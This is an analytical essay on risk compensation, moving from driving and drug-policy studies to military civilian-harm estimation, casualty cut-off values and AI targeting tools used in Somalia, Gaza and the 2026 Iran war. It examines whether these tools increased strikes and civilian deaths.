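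Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a NASCAR rule that made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews, who had no say in how hard the drivers raced.

Formula One drivers may have taken enough extra risk to cancel the benefit of safety changes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying if they crashed than to safety changes in general.

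Safeguards can be expected to increase risk-taking more on a racetrack than on a road. *Restrictor plates superspeedway competition* points out that racing drivers are professionals who know the risks. They are also paid to go fast. Humphreys and Frick (2019), in *Prize Structure and Performance*, examined 1,114 NASCAR races and found higher average speeds where the gaps between prizes were larger. Fear of a crash is one of the few things that stop a racing driver from trying a dangerous pass, so a safer car removes an important restraint. A commuter with a new airbag still faces speed limits and traffic, and would save a few minutes at most by driving faster. Part of the contrast may come from measurement, though, because race conditions vary much less than road conditions, which makes a small effect easier to see.

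### Naloxone and the problem of identifying the cause

Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses. US states passed laws to widen access to it at different times, and *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) used those dates to look for riskier drug use. Opioid-related emergency visits and thefts rose after the laws, and deaths did not fall. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14%. Doleac and Mukherjee, quoted in Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It Hard to Get?*, interpreted this to mean that each use had become less risky but the number of uses had grown enough to leave deaths unchanged.

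Emergency visits are a poor measure of drug use, because someone who would have died at home may now survive and go to hospital, which adds a visit even if nobody takes more drugs. In CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018), Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, said the study wrongly assumed that everyone could easily get naloxone as soon as a law passed. States may also have passed these laws because overdoses were getting worse. Fentanyl, a particularly potent opioid, was spreading in the same years. Doleac and Mukherjee saw suggestive evidence that naloxone access had increased fentanyl use, but fentanyl's arrival could also have raised deaths for reasons unrelated to naloxone.

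The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022), kept the main findings but called naloxone's role in reducing harm "clear and important". The economist Sergey Alexeev has since disputed those findings in a replication, where he notes that studies from both before and after 2022 contradict the original paper. He told the drug-policy magazine Filter that blaming naloxone for moral hazard takes hard evidence as well as theory (*Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*). Naloxone is a popular example of risk compensation, but the evidence for it is too weak to rely on when judging another safeguard.

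### When a penalty becomes a price

A fine can also weaken restraint without making anything safer. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which forced a teacher to stay after closing time. Six centres introduced a fine for lateness and four did not (Fines and Fees Justice Center, *A Fine Is A Price*). Late collections rose significantly at the centres with a fine and did not fall again after the fine ended.

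The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. An approval threshold might have a similar effect. A commander who once tried to avoid any civilian deaths could start to treat an expected toll below 5 as allowed. If the comparison holds, withdrawing the tool might not restore the earlier caution. One difference is that the parents paid the fine themselves, while the commander faces no penalty for deaths below the threshold.

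The day-care finding comes from only ten centres, which is limited evidence for a general claim. The original data were weekly averages for each centre, so Gneezy and Rustichini ran a follow-up with more detailed records, which they describe in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues re-examined the finding with online survey experiments in *Is a Fine Still a Price*. Survey respondents don't actually keep a teacher waiting, so these experiments can't settle what real parents would do. Prices often do deter people, as when insurance premiums rise for employers with poor safety records. The day-care result is best read as a warning that a number can replace a moral limit, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

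### What makes a large response more likely

Visibility, one of the factors on Lin's list, isn't enough on its own to make people take more risks. Drivers fasten their own seat belts, so they know the safeguard is there, but Cohen and Einav found no significant change in how they drove.

Whether fear of harm was holding people back seems to matter more. This would explain why racing drivers take more risks when a safeguard is added and commuters mostly don't. It also matches the formal model, in which a careful developer has the most restraint to give up. For an approval office, the equivalent is having proposals that people wanted to approve and refused only because of the expected harm. A safer tool poses much less risk in an office that refused proposals for lack of money or staff.

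The response should also be larger when someone else bears the cost. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used state data from 1970 to 1998 and found that car insurance increased traffic deaths. Alma Cohen also worked on the seat belt study, which used similar methods. Insurance shifts much of the financial cost of a crash from the driver to others, which a seat belt does not do. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies cover different years and safeguards, but it fits the wider pattern that evidence for moral hazard is firmer than evidence for risk compensation.

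### From drivers to institutions

The percentages from road and race studies, including the reassuring results on seat belts, shouldn't be applied to a targeting staff or a bank. Drivers have to feel safer before they drive differently, and many apparently don't. An institution that approves whatever falls below a written limit can take more risks without anyone feeling safer. Once a new tool brings the estimated harm from a strike under that limit, the rule permits the strike.

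Institutions also differ from drivers in that some people propose actions and others approve them. Planners who see that proposals with low harm estimates get approved can submit more of them, so approvals can grow even if the approver is as cautious as before. But staff and budgets limit how many proposals an institution can carry out, and a superior can cap approvals or tighten the threshold when a tool is introduced, a kind of control no one has over a driver's sense of safety.

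Risk compensation should be easier to measure in institutions that record their refusals than in drivers, because researchers can't see the risks a driver considered and rejected. If an institution keeps records only of what it approved, researchers can't see the risks it rejected either.

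## Estimating civilian harm before a military strike

The US military has a written procedure for using estimates of civilian harm to authorize strikes. The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01). A later version is secret, so some details may have changed.

The procedure helps commanders meet two duties under the law of war. They must take precautions, which Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* describes as verifying that the target is lawful, considering less harmful ways to get the same result, and giving a warning if circumstances permit. The precautions required depend on what is feasible. For example, a commander may not be able to check a target with a drone that another unit needs more. Commanders must also obey the *proportionality rule*, which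 forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law doesn't set a numerical threshold for "excessive" harm.

### Five questions and five levels

Planners have to answer five questions before an attack:

1. Can they identify the target, with reasonable certainty, as a lawful military one?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
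3. Could they reduce the harm with another weapon or method of attack and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians do they think the attack will injure or kill?
5. Would that harm be excessive, and does the decision need to go to a higher commander?

Analysts work through these questions in up to five levels of assessment. At level 1, they identify the target and search a wide area around it for anything civilian. At levels 2 to 4, they use increasingly detailed information about the weapon, the method of attack and the nearby buildings to look for a way to attack that keeps civilians outside the danger area.

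Each level produces a result of "low" or "high". If the result is high, the analysts move to the next level. A low result normally ends the analysis, and the procedure supports the strike under the restrictions that produced that result. The restrictions increase with each level, and so does the risk that the attack will fail or endanger friendly forces. Planners therefore have good reason to stop at the first low result, even if a further level would have identified a safer option.

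Analysts reach level 5 when they have run out of ways to reduce the harm and some still looks unavoidable. Certain targets, such as buildings with both civilian and military uses, go to level 5 automatically. Analysts estimate casualties by multiplying the area of each affected building by the usual number of people per unit of area, then adjusting for how close the building is to the explosion. They make separate estimates for day and night.

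The analysts then compare the total with the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a number in the rules of engagement for that operation. If the total is at or below the cut-off, the result is "low". If it is above, the result is "high", and the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve the strike unless they have delegated that power.

"Low" can therefore describe very different strikes. At level 1 it means analysts found nothing civilian in the search area, while at level 5, with a cut-off of 30, it could mean 25 expected casualties. To guard against confusion, the Joint Chiefs of Staff have every label show the level and the casualty estimate, and they warn commanders in the instruction that any level 5 strike carries a significant risk to civilians.

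In an example from training slides by Van Hoofstat (2017), planners estimate that an attack on a headquarters would cause 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, so they allow only a night attack. With a cut-off of 30, only the day attack would need approval from Washington. If Washington would have refused the day attack, the night attack is a marginal approval.

### What the estimate leaves out

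The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders not to treat the estimate as exact or as a prediction of what an attack will do. The estimate allows for the normal inaccuracy of weapons, but not for malfunctions, delivery errors during the operation, or an operator's decision to change the method of attack. Analysts are supposed to count predictable crowds, such as a parade or rush-hour traffic, but the estimate leaves out civilians whose presence can't be predicted, such as people walking down the street or driving past.

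These omissions tend to make the estimate too low, but other assumptions push it up. Analysts round the total up to the next whole number. If they have no better information about who is inside a building with both civilian and military uses, they count everyone there as a civilian. The instruction alone does not show which errors are larger.

In a note on the first of the five questions, the Joint Chiefs say that most incidents of civilian harm result from misidentified targets. A better casualty estimate can't fix this, because analysts generally count the civilians around a target and assume that the target is military. If planners mistake a family's house for a militia base, the estimate may leave out the family. If the house stands alone, the strike could get a "low" rating at level 1.

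*Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites official accounts that flawed or incomplete information contributed to two well-known US strikes, one at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019 and another in Kabul in the last days of the US presence in Afghanistan.

### The history of the cut-off value

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traces the cut-off to the first day of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, when he headed a unit that operated Predator drones. He told Defense Daily that his unit had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar and wanted to strike. A military lawyer stopped them because they couldn't prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards rather than civilians. Omar got into his car, and they lost him.

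According to Gersten, US Central Command, which ran the war, held a conference several months later to agree on cut-off values in advance. A commander could then tell a doubtful lawyer, in Gersten's words, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in." (NCV is the military's abbreviation for the cut-off value.) If Gersten is right, one purpose of the cut-off was to make strikes easier to approve. But this is one person's account, and he thinks the cut-off was a poor substitute for a commander's judgement.

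During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike expected to cause about 30 or more civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* says his approval was required for estimates above 30, while Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for that war, said referral began at exactly 30. Senator John Kerry gave the limit as 50 in a question to the Pentagon, reprinted in Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009). He cited a New York Times report, Gordon's *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (2003), which is the usual source for the figure of 30. Kerry may have confused the limit with the number of strikes Rumsfeld approved, which he also gave as more than 50.

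Later limits varied with the politics of each war. McNeal's *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* reports that in Afghanistan around 2010, a pre-planned strike needed approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense if planners expected even one civilian casualty. In the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, Gersten says, the limit was zero for most targets until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. *Civilian casualties are not inevitable*, a 2017 Los Angeles Times article by Nick McDonell, cites officials who said commanders there could accept up to 10 civilian deaths for a critical target.

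A limit of zero can also cause harm. The retired Air Force general David Deptula told Defense Daily that it went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His argument is the same as the one for marginal approvals, and its strength depends on how much each refused strike would have shortened the war.

The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said it had been neither effective nor useful. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm that covered far more than the approval of single strikes. More recently, the Trump administration lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force, according to current and former officials in a news investigation quoted by Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Killed Civilian Protection Program, Leading to Killing Civilians*. This can have the same effect as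 raising a cut-off, because fewer strikes then go to a senior official.

### How a limit for review becomes an allowance

Formally, the cut-off determines only who makes the decision. Under a cut-off of 30 expected deaths, a strike expected to kill 10 people could still be illegal if the target is unimportant, and a strike above the cut-off could be lawful. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025) cites the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, who explains that the number was meant to make commanders refer decisions to their superiors, not to measure how much harm the law allows.

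Some people who used the number describe it as permission. In Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up*, Garlasco says that killing up to 29 people in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem". For Gersten's commander, an estimate of 4 against a limit of 6 is enough to decide. In both cases, comparing the estimate with the cut-off replaces the fifth question, whether this target is worth those lives. The planners may have placed a high value on Saddam Hussein, but the same shortcut is available for a minor target.

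The cut-off also gives planners a reason to bring an estimate just below it, because they then avoid the delay of asking a superior. They can do this by making the attack safer, which is the purpose of the procedure, but analysts also have some discretion over the estimate. When the buildings near a target differ in strength, analysts can assess the nearest one, the weakest one or each separately, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that assuming weaker buildings can produce a higher estimate. Analysts have to be consistent and tell the commander what they assumed, but their choice could still determine whether a strike needs approval from Washington.

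Reviewing strikes above the cut-off may not have restrained commanders much either. The journalist Andrew Cockburn, quoted by Business Insider, reports that commanders in the Iraq war asked at least fifty times for clearance to risk 30 or more civilian lives, and that superiors never refused. Gersten says that when he woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100".

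A review can restrain planners even if it never refuses a request, because people may not ask for what they expect a superior to reject. A senior official told Human Rights Watch that planners in 2003 reviewed over 11,000 aim points for high collateral damage and dropped or modified many of them. They took a list of 24 to 28 targets with high estimates to President Bush and struck 20. Some of the restraint therefore came before anyone asked for approval. The official and Cockburn may also have been counting different strikes.

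Strikes also killed far fewer civilians than the limit would have allowed. The US-led coalition acknowledged 4,589 strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2016, and McDonell calculates that a limit of 10 civilian deaths per strike would have permitted 45,890 deaths. The monitoring group Airwars counted at least 2,831, and the US had confirmed only 220. McDonell adds that the military usually expects no civilian casualties and plans its strikes to avoid them. The limit probably matters most for the minority of strikes with estimates close to it.

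Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that there is strong evidence that civilians fare better when the cut-off is low. This is plausible but hard to test by comparison, because the military relaxed its rules in late 2016, during the battle for the densely populated city of Mosul, where more civilians would probably have died under any limit.

### McNeal's evidence for the procedure

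The law professor Gregory McNeal makes the best empirical case for the procedure. He found that under 1% of the pre-planned operations that used it caused any civilian casualties. In 70% of the cases with casualties, the military had misidentified the target, and in 22% a weapon had malfunctioned. A commander had knowingly accepted civilian harm for the sake of a military gain in only 8%. So fewer than one operation in 1,250 harmed civilians because a commander had accepted that harm in advance.

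The breakdown fits the note in the 2009 instruction about misidentified targets. Identification failures and malfunctions, which the casualty estimate does not cover, caused 92% of the incidents. This is partly a sign of success, since if planners are good at keeping civilians out of the blast, the remaining harm will come mostly from other causes. But further work on the casualty estimate would prevent few incidents, and a commander who trusts a low estimate may not check carefully enough that the target is the right one.

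McNeal's figures cover operations under US Central Command, whose area includes Iraq and Afghanistan. In his *Guest Post* for the legal site Lawfare, McNeal says he drew on interviews, training materials, press reports, and documents from lawsuits, freedom of information requests and WikiLeaks. He called the paper a draft and invited corrections. Much of this material comes from the military, so the rate's accuracy depends on how well the military knew whom it killed. Official counts can be far lower than outside ones, as they were in the later war against Islamic State (220 deaths compared with 2,831).

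The figures also exclude the strikes most likely to go wrong, which are emergency air support for troops under fire. These strikes need not follow the full procedure. McNeal mentions that a special operations task force in Afghanistan found civilian casualties more likely when such strikes hit walled compounds. Its commander limited the use of air power against compounds, and the number of incidents fell dramatically. The decrease came from allowing fewer dangerous strikes rather than from estimating their harm more precisely.

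Even if the rate is accurate, it can't show whether the procedure led to more strikes. McNeal counts operations that went ahead, with no record of those that commanders refused or would have refused without an estimate. Cutting the share of harmful strikes from 3% to 1%, for example, would still have left more harmful strikes if approvals had more than tripled. The rate also measures incidents, not deaths, so a strike that kills one person counts the same as one that kills a hundred. The campaigns in Gaza, Somalia and Iran give more direct evidence about the number of strikes (see the next section).

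### Whether counting displaces precaution

Dorsey, writing about AI systems that help commanders choose and assess targets, argues that counting expected deaths weakens the law. The law requires constant care to spare civilians, and attackers must take every feasible precaution. Dorsey reads proportionality as a final safeguard against harm that remains after those precautions. Setting a cut-off for expected deaths reverses this emphasis, Dorsey argues, because planners start thinking early about how many deaths they are allowed to cause, and look for a justification instead of ways to avoid harm.

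Several habits of mind could produce this change. One is anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls later judgements towards it, even after new information arrives. The harm commanders accept in one strike can also become the starting point for planning the next, so the level they accept may drift upward. A death count also leaves out some harms the law covers, such as injuries and the loss of homes.

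AI could make all of this worse by producing targets and estimates faster than anyone can question them. Commanders who routinely follow a system's advice may also lose the skill to judge without it. Dorsey's evidence includes a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after relying on AI. It is uncertain whether the same would happen to commanders.

Other legal scholars share parts of this concern. *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* (Gunneflo and Noll, 2023) argues that proportionality has grown from a specific rule into a "master norm" that reshapes other rules. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* warns of a trend towards using law designed for protection to justify destruction.

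As written, the US procedure follows the order that Dorsey wants. Planners consider less harmful ways to attack at the third question, before they estimate casualties at the fourth and weigh them at the fifth. McNeal complains that most commentators overlook these earlier steps. Dorsey's argument is stronger as an account of how people use the procedure under pressure, as Gersten's story illustrates. A planner who knows the cut-off in advance can tell when it is safe to stop looking for precautions, whatever the order of the questions.

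### The case for explicit estimates

Without the estimate, commanders would rely on their own judgement, which has a poor record in hurried strikes. Human Rights Watch investigated the 2003 air war in Iraq and found that the estimates mostly worked well for targets planned in advance. The main exception was fifty rapid strikes on Iraqi leaders. Officers did not always make adequate estimates for these strikes because they thought they had no time. None of the strikes killed its intended target, and four killed 42 civilians.

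This comparison is somewhat unfair to unaided judgement. The leaders were hiding in crowded cities, and the military located some of them from satellite phones that gave a position only to within 100 metres. A careful casualty estimate for the wrong house would not have saved the people inside, but it might have shown how many people lived nearby and led a commander to ask for better evidence.

In March 2017, US forces bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers, and the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. According to documents that Defense Daily describes, planners hadn't made even an informal estimate of civilian harm just before the strike, because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops and earlier surveillance had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there. Bad weather had prevented video monitoring of the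 building for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general in charge would have refused the strike if he had known about the civilians. A formal estimate would have required someone to ask who was in the building, though it might still have missed them.

Supporters of numerical limits make a similar point. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that a limit forces commanders to discuss which civilian casualties are acceptable. Woods thinks this matters most in air campaigns, because those ordering the strikes have so little contact with the people living below. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) finds that US forces have reduced civilian harm while remaining militarily effective, although they have applied methods for doing so inconsistently.

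Another advantage of an explicit estimate is that people can later compare it with what happened. The US military has rarely made this comparison. A 2018 study quoted in Defense Daily found that the estimation process had "never been calibrated with real world data". Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the study, says that strikes on buildings regularly cause casualties that nobody expected when the strike was approved. Garlasco recalls using old census figures in 2003, and says that the military hardly ever checks expected deaths against actual ones. Such checks would have to allow for strikes being more likely to win approval when their estimates are too low.

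The Pentagon's spokesman told Defense Daily that it is generally not practical to isolate the effect of one estimation tool, because many things influence civilian casualties. Lewis strongly disagrees, but the two may be talking about different tasks. It is hard to work out how many deaths a tool has prevented, since nobody sees the strikes that would have happened without it. Comparing the estimate for a strike with its actual toll is much simpler, though someone has to find out who died. Garlasco points out that the United Nations has investigated air strikes in dangerous places, and thinks the US military could do the same. The results could favour either side of the argument, because according to the 2018 study, the estimates might be too high for some kinds of strike and too low for others.

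## Whether harm estimates have led to more strikes

No public record allows a comparison of how many strikes commanders approved with and without a tool under the same rules. The closest evidence comes from Somalia, Gaza and Iran, but in all three, leaders loosened the rules for strikes around the time they introduced the tools or began to rely on them heavily.

Some tools estimate civilian harm, as the US procedure does, while others find targets. A tool that finds targets can lead to more strikes by giving commanders more proposals, even if nobody thinks the strikes have become safer.

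### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video and other images. It reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, Shabibi (2026) compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after that date. The table uses the investigation's figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

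| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians instead of 79, so about 19 of the additional deaths came from the increase in deaths per strike. In both periods, a strike that harmed civilians killed between two and three of them on average, so deaths per strike rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians.

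The evidence is stronger for a rise in the number of strikes than for a rise in deaths per strike. Eight more deaths in the first period would have made deaths per strike equal in the two periods, and a single strike can kill that many. But even if deaths per strike didn't rise, there is no sign that they fell. Somalia therefore doesn't fit the pattern in which a tool makes each strike safer and extra strikes offset the gain. Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir, which took on the work after Google withdrew in 2018, replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

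A change of policy could explain the figures even if AI had no effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed that rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. A looser rule would increase both the number of strikes and the toll per strike, since the strikes it adds tend to be more dangerous.

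Vetting may also have been poor for reasons unrelated to the formal rules or the AI. The Mail & Guardian quoted a drone pilot and strike analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 as saying there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes", in contrast to his experience in Afghanistan. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of Shabibi's article, reports that Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. If the Pentagon preferred to try new technology where mistakes mattered least to it, AI and lax oversight would occur together even if neither caused the other.

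The later history of the campaign also suggests that policy explains changes in the number of strikes. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* counts only 31 declared strikes in Somalia under President Biden, after Maven's arrival. President Trump loosened the rules again when he returned to office, and US forces carried out a record 124 strikes in 2025, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). They had carried out at least 104 more in 2026 by 1 December.

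These official counts aren't comparable with Airwars' figures, which include alleged strikes, and the fighting on the ground changed too. Still, the military had AI for finding targets throughout, and the number of strikes fell and then rose. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, so nobody can use official figures to check whether casualties per strike have changed since then.

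A tool that finds targets could directly increase the number of strikes, as a case in Syria shows. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. The strike wouldn't have happened without Maven if nobody else would have noticed the vehicle.

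Much depends on the tool's accuracy. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Maven's rate dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Manson gives similarly low figures for the first models in unfamiliar terrain, but these may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on drone footage from there.

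The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi writes that it is "nigh impossible" to work out AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

### Gaza's limit of 20 civilians

Within hours of the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers approve strikes in Gaza that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Officers could now bomb ordinary fighters at home among their relatives and neighbours, whereas previously they could do so only when the fighters were alone outside. This account comes from a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, which Reuters summarises in *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*.

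The military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk. Such a limit is one way to control harm that builds up over many approvals. On a few occasions, the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians.

Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, according to the investigation quoted in Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. That was almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any comparable period anywhere.

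From November 2023 the military tightened the rules and halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk to hit a low-level target, but the rules were still far more permissive than before the war. The military acknowledged to The New York Times that it had changed its rules after the attack, but said its forces had consistently used lawful methods.

To apply a limit of 20, an officer needs a number to compare with it. The military often got this number from a simple model based on phone use, which Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each several city blocks in size. An automatic system compared phone and Wi-Fi activity in each sector with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Intelligence officers then assumed that the residents of any building had left at the same rate as the rest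 of the sector. If half of a sector's residents had left, a building that used to house ten people would be counted as housing five.

### How a neighbourhood average fails for one building

Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 buildings with ten residents each, and half of the 1,000 residents leave. The model estimates five people in every building. But families tend to leave or stay together, and those who stay may crowd into the same few places. The remaining 500 people might be in 20 buildings, with 25 in each and the other 80 empty. The average would still be five, although no building would have five people in it. Under a limit of 20, an officer could approve a strike on any of the buildings, including those with 25 people, which are over the limit.

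The military picks buildings because of who is in them, so these errors may not balance out as they would if it picked at random. Human Rights Watch describes a tool called "Where's Daddy?", which uses phone tracking to alert operators when a suspect enters a particular place, reportedly often the family home. A family is less likely to have abandoned a home that the suspect has just entered. In the example, buildings picked at random would have five people inside on average, but if the military hits only occupied buildings, the average is 25, five times the estimate. A model that works for tracking an evacuation can therefore give estimates that are far too low for the strikes that officers approve.

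The data had other problems. Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, and this kind of system cannot distinguish a phone with a dead battery from one whose owner has left. Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data that the military had posted online by mistake. The population figures in that data matched a ten-year-old census.

Just Security acknowledges that statistics can sometimes be more accurate than conventional intelligence. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 tanks a month. Intelligence reports had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed that it was 245. But a good sample is enough to estimate a total like this, not to establish what an officer in Gaza needed to know about one building on one night.

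Just Security says the military could have checked the model's estimates, because it could watch any building in Gaza within minutes, but it typically didn't look at the homes it was about to bomb. American officers had warned that the model was inaccurate, but the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so its officers couldn't find out how far off the estimates were. The military hasn't publicly defended the method in detail. Just Security expects it would argue that a rough estimate was better than none when nothing more precise was available early in the war, and that Hamas made precautions harder by using civilians as shields.

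Whether the model led to more strikes depends on what officers would have done without it. If the rules had made them watch each building first, they could have approved far fewer strikes, and they would have refused some after seeing who was inside. If they would have bombed without an estimate, the model didn't increase the number of strikes. An Israeli inquiry into an earlier strike gives some support to the first possibility. In that strike, in 2002, the military killed a Hamas leader and 14 bystanders, and the inquiry concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if planners had put enough resources into examining the expected harm.

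### Lavender and the supply of targets

The Israeli military reportedly used other tools to decide whom and what to attack. One of them, Lavender, scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. According to reports that Human Rights Watch reviewed, officers set the score above which someone can become a target.

Human Rights Watch bases its technical account on a presentation and a book by Israeli officers, which describe Lavender or a very similar system. The developers start with people the military already suspects, and the system looks for others with similar characteristics. These could include belonging to a chat group with a suspect, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Civilians also do these things, especially when war forces them to move.

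Lowering the required score adds the targets for whom the system has the weakest evidence. They are like marginal approvals, except that the officer has relaxed the standard of proof instead of the limit on harm. The change can also distort the harm estimate, because officers who treat a civilian as a fighter leave that person out of the expected civilian toll.

The Israeli military has described a tool like Lavender only as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where officers used any of these tools, or what other intelligence they used alongside them. Israeli officers have said publicly that their tools generate targets much faster than the older methods did. That speed would remove one practical limit on the number of strikes, but commanders made the decision to bomb low-ranking fighters at home.

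### Iran in 2026

The war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how quickly a military can now find and strike targets. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven.

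Senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

News reports disagree about how large a role Claude, Anthropic's AI model, played in choosing targets. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day as part of Maven. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

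We can't tell from the speed of the campaign how many strikes there would have been without AI. The government had ordered an extensive assault, and the military would have looked for thousands of targets with any method it had. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, more strikes were the tool's purpose rather than a side effect of making each strike look safer.

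Policy had also changed before the war. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration had lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force, widened the categories of permitted targets and ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. Weapons experts identified the remains of a Tomahawk missile, and the US is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided weapons had hit the school, so a stray missile is unlikely.

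The school stood next to an Iranian naval base and had once been part of it, but a wall had separated the two for about ten years. According to news reports on the military's preliminary findings, officers at Central Command used outdated intelligence to set the target coordinates. President Trump denied that the US was responsible and suggested that Iran was. By June the US had not officially admitted causing the deaths.

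Accounts of AI's role conflict. Anonymous officials told The New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Semafor notes that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite images with earlier ones.

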